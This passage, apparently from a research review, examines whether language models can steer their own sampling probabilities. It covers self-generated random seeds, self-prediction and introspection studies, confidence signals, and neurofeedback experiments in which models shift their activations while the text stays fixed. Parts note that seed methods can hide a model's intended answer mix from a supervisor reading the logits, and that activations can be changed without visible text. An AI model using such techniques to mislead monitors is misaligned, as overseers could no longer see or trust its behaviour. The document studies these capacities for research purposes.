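More reasoning seems to improve the randomness. Misaki and Akiba had s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, write whole numbers from 0 to 127, and the numbers became much more uniform as its reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning also produced less repetitive strings at temperature 0, from which they conclude that a model can create high-entropy strings without randomness in the sampler. This conclusion is too strong. At temperature 0 the model wrote the 100 strings in sequence, so each could differ from the ones before it, but running the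 sequence again should give the same strings, apart from hardware effects, and a string that is the same in every run is useless as a seed.

### When the seed is biased

Results for self-written seeds seem to conflict. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written algorithm that starts from a number the model picks, and it barely helped. The string method greatly improved the same model's answers. Both methods give the model a rule for turning a seed into an answer, but the seed varies more in one than in the other.

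A fixed rule maps each seed to one answer, so the most common answer must be at least as frequent as the most common seed. When asked for a random number, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78 percent of calls. If it picked 42 as its seed equally often, any fixed rule, even if applied perfectly, would give some answer a probability of at least 78 percent, so the model could not simulate a fair coin or even a 70/30 split.

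A calculation can look convincing without making a model's answer random. When Gu, De and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for a random letter, it chose the seed 1234, squared it to get 1,522,756, took the digits 2275 from the middle and divided by 26. The remainder, 13, gave the letter m. The arithmetic is correct, but 1234 is such an obvious seed that many runs could choose it, and all of those that followed the same steps would answer m.

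A long string can avoid this problem because the complete string rarely repeats, even if some characters are much more common than others. But the calculation has to use the characters that vary. Misaki and Akiba describe a failure in which QwQ-32B used only the first character of its string, which was often the same. On a fair coin, the string prompt raised QwQ-32B's average error from 0.0024 to 0.0034, although that difference is small compared with the variation between repetitions.

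*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* measures how biased such strings are by asking six models for random 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters. None of the models used the characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Those eight characters add the same amount to the sum each time, so any randomness has to come from the rest of the string.

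Their method, dual-seed comparison, tries to cancel the bias by comparing two strings:

1. The model writes two random strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. At each position, it writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number N.
4. It divides N by 65,536 to get a number u between 0 and 1.
5. It converts u into a draw from the requested distribution, just as it would convert a supplied random number.

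If the two characters at a position are independent and come from the same distribution, the first is higher as often as the second. A preference for certain characters affects both strings equally and cancels, except when the characters are the same. Such ties count as 0, so if γ is the probability of a tie,

P(1) = (1 − γ) / 2

Even if a model used only 29 characters, each equally often, this would be 48.3 percent.

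The researchers tested five models on five continuous distributions, with 200 draws in each of five repetitions. They report the largest difference between the actual and requested share of numbers below any threshold. The results for a uniform number between 0 and 1 were:

| Model | Plain request | One string | Two strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
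| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would exceed 0.096 about 5 percent of the time. Two strings gave the smallest error in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. A simplified version without the shuffling also helped Qwen3.5-9B spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions more evenly across the options. With a plain request, 64 percent of the correct answers were option C. This fell to 38 percent with one string, and with two strings each option had close to 25 percent of the correct answers.

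The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of a second string. The dual-seed prompt gives every step of the calculation, while the single-string prompt only includes an instruction to let the seed guide sampling. The single-string method was also designed for choosing among options, where small errors matter less than in generating a precise decimal. These differences probably partly explain why one string looked almost as good as a random number generator in one paper and much worse in the other.

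A further test shows that the strings remain the main problem. The researchers used a program to do all the steps after the models had written their strings, so arithmetic mistakes could not affect the result. For Claude Opus 4.6 and a uniform target, the error was 0.342 with the original strings, 0.137 after the model's own shuffling and 0.055 with strings from a conventional random number generator. The model's two strings evidently shared patterns that the comparison could not cancel, and shuffling removed only some of them.

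Arithmetic mistakes had surprisingly little effect. MiniMax-M2.5 got the comparison in step 2 right in only 6 to 24 percent of attempts, yet for four of the five distributions its later steps changed the error by less than 0.02. Wrong calculations can still give the right overall proportions if the mistakes don't favour particular answers, so checking the proportions doesn't show that a model followed the stated procedure.

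### Certainty at the answer token

All the seed methods work by making the answer depend on earlier text. Once a model has written that its sum is 516, the last digit is 6 and the answer is therefore A, it only has to copy that conclusion. In every run, the model can then put nearly all its probability on one answer, so a supervisor who reads the logits at the answer token doesn't see the intended 70/30 mix.

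The uncertainty appears in the token distributions earlier, while the model is writing the string, but it is hard to read as uncertainty about A and B. In the example, the codes of the first five characters add up to 407, so the answer will be A if the last character's code ends in a digit from 3 to 9. To find the probability of A at that point, a reader would have to know the rule and add up the probabilities of all the characters that satisfy it. If the string was in the prompt instead, the model need not be uncertain at any token.

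It is still unclear how strongly the reasoning settles the answer. Gu, De and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may already have determined the answer, so they read logits only with reasoning switched off. They did not measure this effect. In one of their examples, according to a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, its imagined generator produced a 3, but the model answered 8. The summary may omit later reasoning, or the answer may not have followed from the reasoning at all, so near certainty at the answer token needs to be checked in each case.

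When the answer token is nearly certain, the seed methods affect only the distribution of answers across runs. A reasoning model that always answers A and one that mixes A and B perfectly across runs could both assign A a probability near 1 in a given run, so the logits at that token couldn't be used to distinguish them.

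## Whether models can predict their own outputs and probabilities

A model needs some information about a probability's starting value to move it by a chosen amount. For example, to get within five percentage points of a 70/30 split by adjusting an existing preference, it must estimate its starting logit gap to within about a quarter of a nat.

Three abilities are easy to confuse: predicting one's likely answer, knowing whether that answer is right, and knowing the token distribution in numbers. Only the third gives the size of the gap. A model can correctly predict that it will answer A whether the gap is 0.1 nats or 10, and it can have good reason to doubt an answer even when it gives that answer a token probability of 0.99.

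Most researchers in this area look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an observer could not recover from its inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. Control over probabilities doesn't strictly require privileged access, since a model could have learned from public text that chatbots overuse the number 42 and avoid it for that reason. But such facts describe typical behaviour and don't reveal the logit gap on a new prompt.

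### Predicting an answer before giving it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour. A typical question contains a prompt, such as the start of a Wikipedia sentence, and asks for the second character of the response the model would give. Asking for the whole response would be too easy, since the model could ignore the surrounding question and continue the sentence. The models had to answer immediately, and the researchers checked each prediction against what the model wrote at temperature 0.

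Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33 to 49 percent on sets of prompts it had not seen. Before this training, the models did about as well as a program that always guessed the most common answer to that type of question.

The researchers then tested whether the examples had simply taught GPT-4o patterns in its behaviour that any other model could learn too. They trained pairs of models on the same model's behaviour, with the same number of examples. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the results can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's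 predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. The model had therefore not just memorised facts about itself during the earlier training.

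They suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers might compute that the next word would be "Fuji", and later layers might then extract its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a single forward pass is too short to simulate a whole story. The models could not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

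The advantage also disappeared on some short answers. Asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 percent of the time.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access. They do not count it as introspection in a strong sense, because the model would only be running its ordinary computation and would not need a separate representation of its own states. This distinction matters less for control over probabilities, because a simulated answer would be useful to a model trying to change that answer whether or not the simulation counts as introspection.

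### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model might predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, size and design, so they would probably predict each other poorly even if neither had privileged access to itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by comparing models that are almost identical. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random starting point of their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities of the sentences themselves:

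direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

To measure the prompted preference, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the log-probabilities of the possible replies. They then calculated how well model A's prompted preferences correlated with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself.

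Suppose model A's prompted preferences have a correlation of 0.20 with its own direct preferences, 0.12 with those of an unrelated model, and 0.20 with those of a nearly identical model. A's answers then contain nothing specific to A, even though they match A's preferences better than the unrelated model's. Privileged access would show up as a higher correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences than the similarity between models predicts.

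The researchers found no such advantage. The correlation between a model's prompted answers and its own probabilities was low, never above 0.25, and no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a very similar model. When the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

They repeated the test with a choice between two possible next words, which is closer to a token distribution. Some texts were nonsense or random word sequences, so that models couldn't agree just because they all knew the right answer. Again they found that a model had no advantage in predicting itself.

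This is a well-controlled negative result, but the prompts asked about English, not about the model. A model can answer "Which sentence is better?" from its knowledge of grammar, without working out which sentence it would be more likely to write. The experiment shows that models don't use special access to their own probabilities when they make ordinary judgements about language. A prompt that asked directly for those probabilities might work better, as might training. Song and colleagues point out that the models in *Looking Inward* needed fine-tuning to show much self-knowledge, and that its comparison did not control for similarity.

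*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two studies by attributing self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes text. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results on privileged access mixed, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models have such access without fine-tuning.

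### Predicting a word or a later choice

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without training them for self-prediction. In one task, the models had to name the k-th word of the response they would give to a prompt, for k from 1 to 10, without reasoning first. The researchers chose open-ended prompts that different models answer differently, so that general knowledge of what chatbots write would not be enough to do well. Scores ranged from 38 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

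These scores are evidence that models can often predict a few words of their own output. They provide little evidence about whether models can predict their own probabilities, because a correct prediction counts the same whether the model would write the word in 55 percent of runs or 99 percent.

Another task concerns a choice that the model makes only after reasoning:

1. The model reasons about an ethical dilemma with two options, ten times, and the researchers average its probabilities for the options into a distribution p.
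2. The model predicts, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. Ten such predictions give a distribution p′.
3. The model answers the dilemma directly, again without reasoning, which gives a distribution p*.

If KL(p, p′) is smaller than KL(p, p*), the prediction is closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate answer is. Naphade and colleagues found that the divergence was much smaller for GPT-5.2's predictions than for its immediate answers. They conclude that the model has latent access to what it would do after reasoning. This would be knowledge of the run distribution, not of the token distribution at the end of any particular chain of thought.

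A simpler explanation, though, is that asking a model to predict its considered choice may just make it answer the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B supports this reading. In one late layer, the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, and copying this attention pattern into the direct answer reproduced 24 percent of the difference between the predicted and direct answers. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A model could improve its answer this way without representing anything about its own future behaviour.

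Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models were not nearly identical to the models they predicted, so similarity could explain this advantage too.

In a small experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training included no such questions. Learning to produce a word seems to have taught the model, to some extent, to predict it, which may help explain where such self-knowledge comes from.

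### Naming one's own temperature

Temperature is a setting outside the model, so a model that could report it would seem to have unusual self-knowledge. Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether their temperature was high or low. One model answered correctly. They counted this as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had then affected the report.

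In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can say whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues instead require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

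They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time they also varied the subject and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so their reports followed the style the prompt had requested.

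In a second experiment, the researchers used only sentences generated at low temperatures (0.5 or less) or high ones (1.5 or more). They compared a model's judgement of the temperature of a sentence it had just written with the judgement of a model that saw only the prompt and the finished sentence. The model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than a different model, and neither did better than chance.

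A model could in principle have an advantage over an outsider at this task. If it gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, the sampler will pick the unlikely one about 9 percent of the time at a temperature of 2, but only about once in 10,000 times at 0.5. A model that tracked the probabilities of its own tokens could therefore estimate the temperature from how often unlikely ones were picked, whereas an outsider would have to guess those probabilities. The failure is some evidence that the models don't use a record of their own token distributions, at least when asked in this way. This evidence is weak because a single short sentence may contain few unlikely tokens, especially from models whose distributions are already very narrow.

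### Knowing whether an answer is right

There is stronger evidence that models have some internal signal of whether they are likely to be right, and that they act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They recorded the token probability of the chosen answer and rescaled it with a temperature fitted on other questions, so that this confidence roughly matched how often the model was right. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to decline to answer.

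GPT-4o used the fifth option, declining to answer, 57 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 64 to 69 percent. The confidence recorded before this option was available predicted when the model would decline. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant information. Much of the variation in when the model declined remained unexplained.

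To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built by contrasting 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to declining with 25 on which it preferred answering only slightly. At the strongest settings, adding the vector lowered the rate at which the model declined to 7 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5 percent.

This shows that the direction controls whether the model answers, but it doesn't clearly show that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the option to decline towards the real answers. But the model always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any of the four answers. The shift is therefore almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. A direction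 that only made answering more likely than declining would give similar results.

The last part of the experiment is the most relevant to deliberate control. The researchers told the models to estimate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o declined more often at higher thresholds, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. The two effects were about equal in size, so the model was evidently combining the threshold with something about its own state.

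It did not combine them accurately. The fitted rule for the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline was approximately

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. An ideal model would have a break-even threshold equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80 percent, GPT-4o's was only 46 percent, so with a threshold of 50 it would decline more often than not, despite being well above it. With a threshold of 70 percent, it would need a confidence of about 93 percent to be equally likely to answer. Some of the mismatch may come from the researchers' rescaling, which the model had no way of knowing. DeepSeek's rule gave confidence nearly the ideal weight, 1.05, while Gemma's gave it 0.66, and Gemma hardly responded to the threshold at all until the researchers reworded the prompt.

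The information that predicts whether a model will be correct may also be available to other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training on Llama3-70B's record of right and wrong answers, predicted whether Llama would be right at least as well as Llama did after the same kind of training. Some questions are hard for every model, and another model can recognise them.

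Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to separate a model's private knowledge about its own correctness from difficulty shared across models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations mostly did no better than probes on another model's. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions, so one model's success was nearly enough to predict the other's.

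The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5 percent, which grew in the deeper layers. On mathematics there was still no advantage. This makes sense if the private part of the signal reflects whether the model has recalled a particular fact. However, a probe finds only what a classifier can extract, and the model itself may not be able to use or report that information.

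### Knowing the probabilities themselves

Of the three abilities, knowledge of the numerical token distribution has the least evidence behind it. The most encouraging result comes from a further test in *Looking Inward*. Binder and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, both as ordinary prompts and as questions about hypothetical behaviour. If a model named "cat" in 60 percent of runs, "bear" in 30 and "bat" in 10, it should predict "a" as the second letter in 70 percent of runs and "e" in 30.

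On a task about the next animal in a list, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training used only responses at temperature 0, which contain no information about how likely the alternatives were, so the model must have got this information elsewhere. Llama improved less on other properties.

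Even so, the model gave one letter per run rather than a probability, and the letters came out in roughly the right proportions. If it simulates its answer internally, its uncertainty between "cat" and "bear" could carry over into uncertainty between "a" and "e" without anything in the network representing the number 0.7.

An error of 8.7 percentage points is also much larger in logits when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 50 percent. Near 50 percent, it corresponds to about a third of a nat, while the 9 points between 90 and 99 percent correspond to 2.4 nats. A model whose probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 could therefore predict its own percentages fairly well and still estimate poorly how far it would need to move its logits.

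Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked models to put their distribution of answers into words, as in "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse." This is much harder than describing a distribution that the prompt supplies, since the model has to find the probabilities itself. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and tested whether a summary was as useful as those samples for filling in missing words in a further answer. A lower score means a closer match. The scores below are in thousandths, averaged over three sets of factual questions:

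| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 real samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

When asked to summarise their possible answers, these models did no better than if they had given a single answer, and usually did worse. Models trained to reason did not do better either. Scores improved when the models were given ten of their own sampled answers to summarise, so they could write a good summary once they had the information.

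On 36 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possible answers after reasoning even though its samples all agreed. It could generate answers that someone might give, but couldn't predict which ones it would give itself. A single ordinary answer is hard to beat in this test because it is the best possible summary whenever all the samples agree. The test covers whole answers, not individual tokens, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model can predict its next-token probabilities.

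Kumaran and colleagues provide another indirect comparison. After each model chose an answer, they showed it the question and its choice again and asked it to rate its confidence in one of ten bands, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence calculated from token probabilities. The correlation should have been much higher if the models had based their ratings on their token distributions. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer could predict part of each measure, largely independently of the other, so the two measures seem to draw on different information.

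The models were rating whether an answer was correct, not how likely they were to give it. None of these experiments directly compared a model's stated next-token probabilities with its logits. But to correct a starting preference by a precise amount, a model would need either a much better estimate of that preference than its stated confidence appears to provide, or an internal estimate that it cannot put into words.

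## Whether models can change their internal activations while the text stays fixed

A model that cannot state its own token probabilities might still be able to change them by changing its activations, because the logits that determine those probabilities are computed from the last layer's vector. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked models to change their activations while the words stayed the same. None of the studies tested logits directly, so any conclusion about token probabilities is an inference.

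The inference can fail, because many changes in activations leave the probabilities almost untouched. Setting aside the rescaling before the unembedding matrix, the logit gap between answers A and B is

z(A) − z(B) = (w(A) − w(B)) · x

where x is the final vector, and w(A) and w(B) are the matrix's columns for the two tokens. If the final vector changes by Δx, the gap changes by (w(A) − w(B)) · Δx. Only the part of the change that lies along w(A) − w(B) matters, and that is one direction out of thousands. A model could activate the concept of bread very strongly while choosing between A and B without moving the gap between them.

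### Neurofeedback with people and with models

Three of the studies adapt neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people learn to regulate a signal from their own brains. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a typical session:

1. The participant sees a fixed picture, such as a face, next to a circle, and tries to make the circle as large as possible.
2. A scanner records the participant's brain activity.
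3. A classifier, which the researchers trained beforehand, converts the activity into a single number.
4. The number sets the size of the circle.
5. The participant tries different mental strategies over many trials and keeps those that enlarge the circle.

Participants don't know what the circle measures. For example, it might reflect how much the classifier predicts they will like the face. The researchers would check afterwards whether participants rate neutral faces as more attractive than before.

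With a language model, researchers record activations instead of brain activity. They usually average the activations over the tokens of a sentence, convert the average into a score or label, and add the result to the conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the conversation.

### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, reported that models can control their internal activations while the text stays fixed. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. For each prompt, the researchers chose one direction in activation space and labelled every sentence according to how far the model's activations for it pointed in that direction. One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others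 were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked by how much of the variation they account for. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

The models then did three tasks. In the reporting task, they predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, they wrote a sentence to match a given label. In implicit control, the researchers also told the model to imitate a label, but they replaced its reply with a sentence chosen at random and measured the activations on that sentence. They expressed control as

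d = (mean when imitating label 1 − mean when imitating label 0) / standard deviation

Models succeeded to some extent at all three tasks. The moral direction was the easiest to control, and the leading principal components were easier than the later ones. Implicit control had much smaller effects than explicit control, and they were close to zero in the early layers. Control was also imprecise. In explicit control, a leading component usually moved less when the prompt's labels were for that component than when they were for other directions.

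A model may not need to read its own activations to do the reporting task, because the words alone contain enough information. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the token vectors that enter the network's first layer. With the same number of examples, these probes predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the models had.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* raises a similar problem with the control tasks. If the sentences with label 1 describe helping people, a model can shift its activations toward that label by writing another such sentence. Replacing the model's reply with a fixed sentence doesn't fully solve this, because the model may still be planning a kind sentence while it processes the replacement, and its activations may reflect that plan.

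This is a good reason to doubt that the models found the direction by inspecting their own activations. But the activations did change while the reply's wording stayed the same. Planning also matters for logits, because a plan to write a particular word should make that word more probable, even if the researchers then force a different one.

### Repeating one sentence for a score

Aoki and colleagues, who wrote *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the labelled examples. They told a model to output one given sentence on every turn and to maximise a score, without telling it what the score measured. After each reply, a probe converted the average activations on the sentence into a probability p, such as the probability that the sentence was positive. The score followed one of three rules:

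- 100p, which rewards positive activations
- 100 − 100p, which rewards negative ones
- a random number from 0 to 100

A model that controlled its activations would raise p under the first rule and lower it under the second. The researchers ran 50-turn sessions on four Llama and Qwen models, using about 250 sentences for each of three topics: sentiment, morality and truth.

For sentiment in the middle layer, p rose over the session under all three rules, even when the scores were random. A rise alone is therefore not evidence of control, so the researchers compared the final value of p under the two informative rules. They also asked the model to judge the sentence, for instance as positive or negative, and compared those judgements. With five layers per model, this made 120 tests, of which 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction.

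Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all 45 effects. But the effects were inconsistent. They appeared in 24 of 40 tests for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for truth, and in 19 of 30 tests on Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 on the larger Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, with d below 0.5 for the probe.

The text of the scores might also cause some of the difference. If p starts above 0.5, the scores in the conversation are high under the first rule and low under the second. High scores may read like praise, which could make the repeated sentence look more positive without any attempt at control. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the large share of significant results for sentiment.

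### Separating the writer from the subject

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, a separate paper from the fine-tuning study by Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, considered three ways in which a model could raise its score:

- It learns from the conversation which sentences score well and writes more like them.
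- It uses access to its own activations to choose sentences.
- It changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

A model can learn which sentences score well without controlling its activations. To isolate the effect of this learning, the researchers split the task between two models, a writer and a subject. The writer composed the sentences and saw the scores, which were computed from the subject's activations as it processed the same conversation. Each of five models acted as writer for every subject, including itself. If access to its own activations helped, a model would change its own scores more than an equally skilled outside writer could.

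The researchers used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the words. Some used directions among the lower-ranked principal components, and others measured how sharply the activations turned from one token to the next. Each score was scaled so that the middle 98 percent of ordinary sentences covered 100 points. In one session, a sentence about secrets in an ancient library scored 78, and a very similar one about a mysterious artifact scored 21.

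Every session with real scores had a matching session with random ones. The effect of feedback was the difference between the two:

τ = average score with real feedback − average score with random feedback

By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The changes in the other three models' scores stayed within one point of zero.

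To judge whether 24 points was more than an outsider could achieve, the researchers fitted a simple model to the 20 pairs with different writers and subjects:

effect ≈ average effect + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

If the average effect is 5 points, a writer's skill adds 12, and a subject's susceptibility adds 3, the expected effect is 20 points. A model paired with itself would need to exceed that total to show an advantage. No model exceeded its expected effect by a significant margin. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as much as their own, so their success comes at least partly from ordinary learning about sentences.

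The comparison can't detect a change in how a model processes every sentence, because that change would occur regardless of who wrote the sentence. But Gemma's and Qwen's scores stayed the same when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences, so any such effect must be small.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested for this effect directly by forcing the same sentence as the model's reply on all 30 turns. The model generated no text, and sessions with the same sentence and instructions differed only in the scores displayed. The researchers measured control as τ under the instruction to maximise minus τ under the instruction to minimise. For example, if real feedback raised a score by 3 points under the instruction to maximise and by 1 point under the instruction to minimise, control would be 2 points. The subtraction cancels any drift common to both.

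Three of the ten models showed control: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Both Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns. Most of their effect was about two thirds of the way through the network, with very little at one third.

If the scores of ordinary sentences followed a normal distribution, 1.8 points would be about 0.08 standard deviations. An effect this small could easily have a mundane cause. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect the model differently under the two instructions, a difference that would not cancel out. Still, the effect in the Qwen models lasted for most of the session and remained after averaging over 42 scores, so it is reasonable evidence that some models' activations respond to feedback while the text stays fixed.

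### Thinking about a named concept

Models produce much larger changes when the prompt names what they should represent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told nine Claude models to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. He measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with a vector for that word. In every model, the alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about the word. Most models still showed some alignment when told not to.

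Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to think about it. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when the prompt contained only a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". It was also weaker when the promised reward depended on the user's thoughts instead of the model's. Associating the word with positive or negative wording therefore doesn't explain the result.

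Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned this test into a benchmark for 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts, such as bread. For each concept, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. This gave a direction for bread, onto which they projected the activations for each token the model wrote. Most measures compare this projection with its value when the prompt contains no such instruction:

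d′ = (mean with instruction − mean without) / standard deviation without

The benchmark has six measures:

- *Engage*: how far "think about bread" raises the projection.
- *Suppress*: how far "do not think about bread" pushes it below the level without an instruction.
- *Dial*: whether the projection follows the order of requested intensities from 1 to 4, where 1.00 is a perfect ranking.
- *Timing*: whether the concept is concentrated in the requested part of the sentence.
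- *Coverage*: the Engage effect on whichever type of word shows it least.
- *Layer*: whether the concept is concentrated in a layer named in the prompt.

The researchers convert each result into a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, and combine the six:

S = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

| Model | Engage | Suppress | Dial | Timing | Coverage | Layer | S |
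| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 3.42 | 0.03 | 0.538 |
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 2.82 | 4.03 | 0.05 | 0.472 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 1.78 | 0.03 | 0.351 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 3.72 | 1.35 | 0.01 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.072 |

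Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, with no clear link to model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, came first, and the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 came nineteenth. In most families, newer models scored lower than older ones. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may explain this, or that newer models may exert control in ways the benchmark doesn't detect.

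No model could target a layer, and hardly any pushed a concept much below its normal level. A model with no control on these two measures and full marks on the other four would get a combined score of only 0.59, so Llama's 0.538 is close to the practical maximum. For Engage, Timing and Coverage, "full control" means doing only slightly better than the best of the 25 models.

The dial is the measure closest to hitting a stated probability, and most models did well on it. But it depends only on the order of the four levels, so a model whose levels barely differed would still score a perfect 1.00 if they were in the right order. The results are good evidence that models can turn a concept up or down by degrees, but not that they can hit a chosen value.

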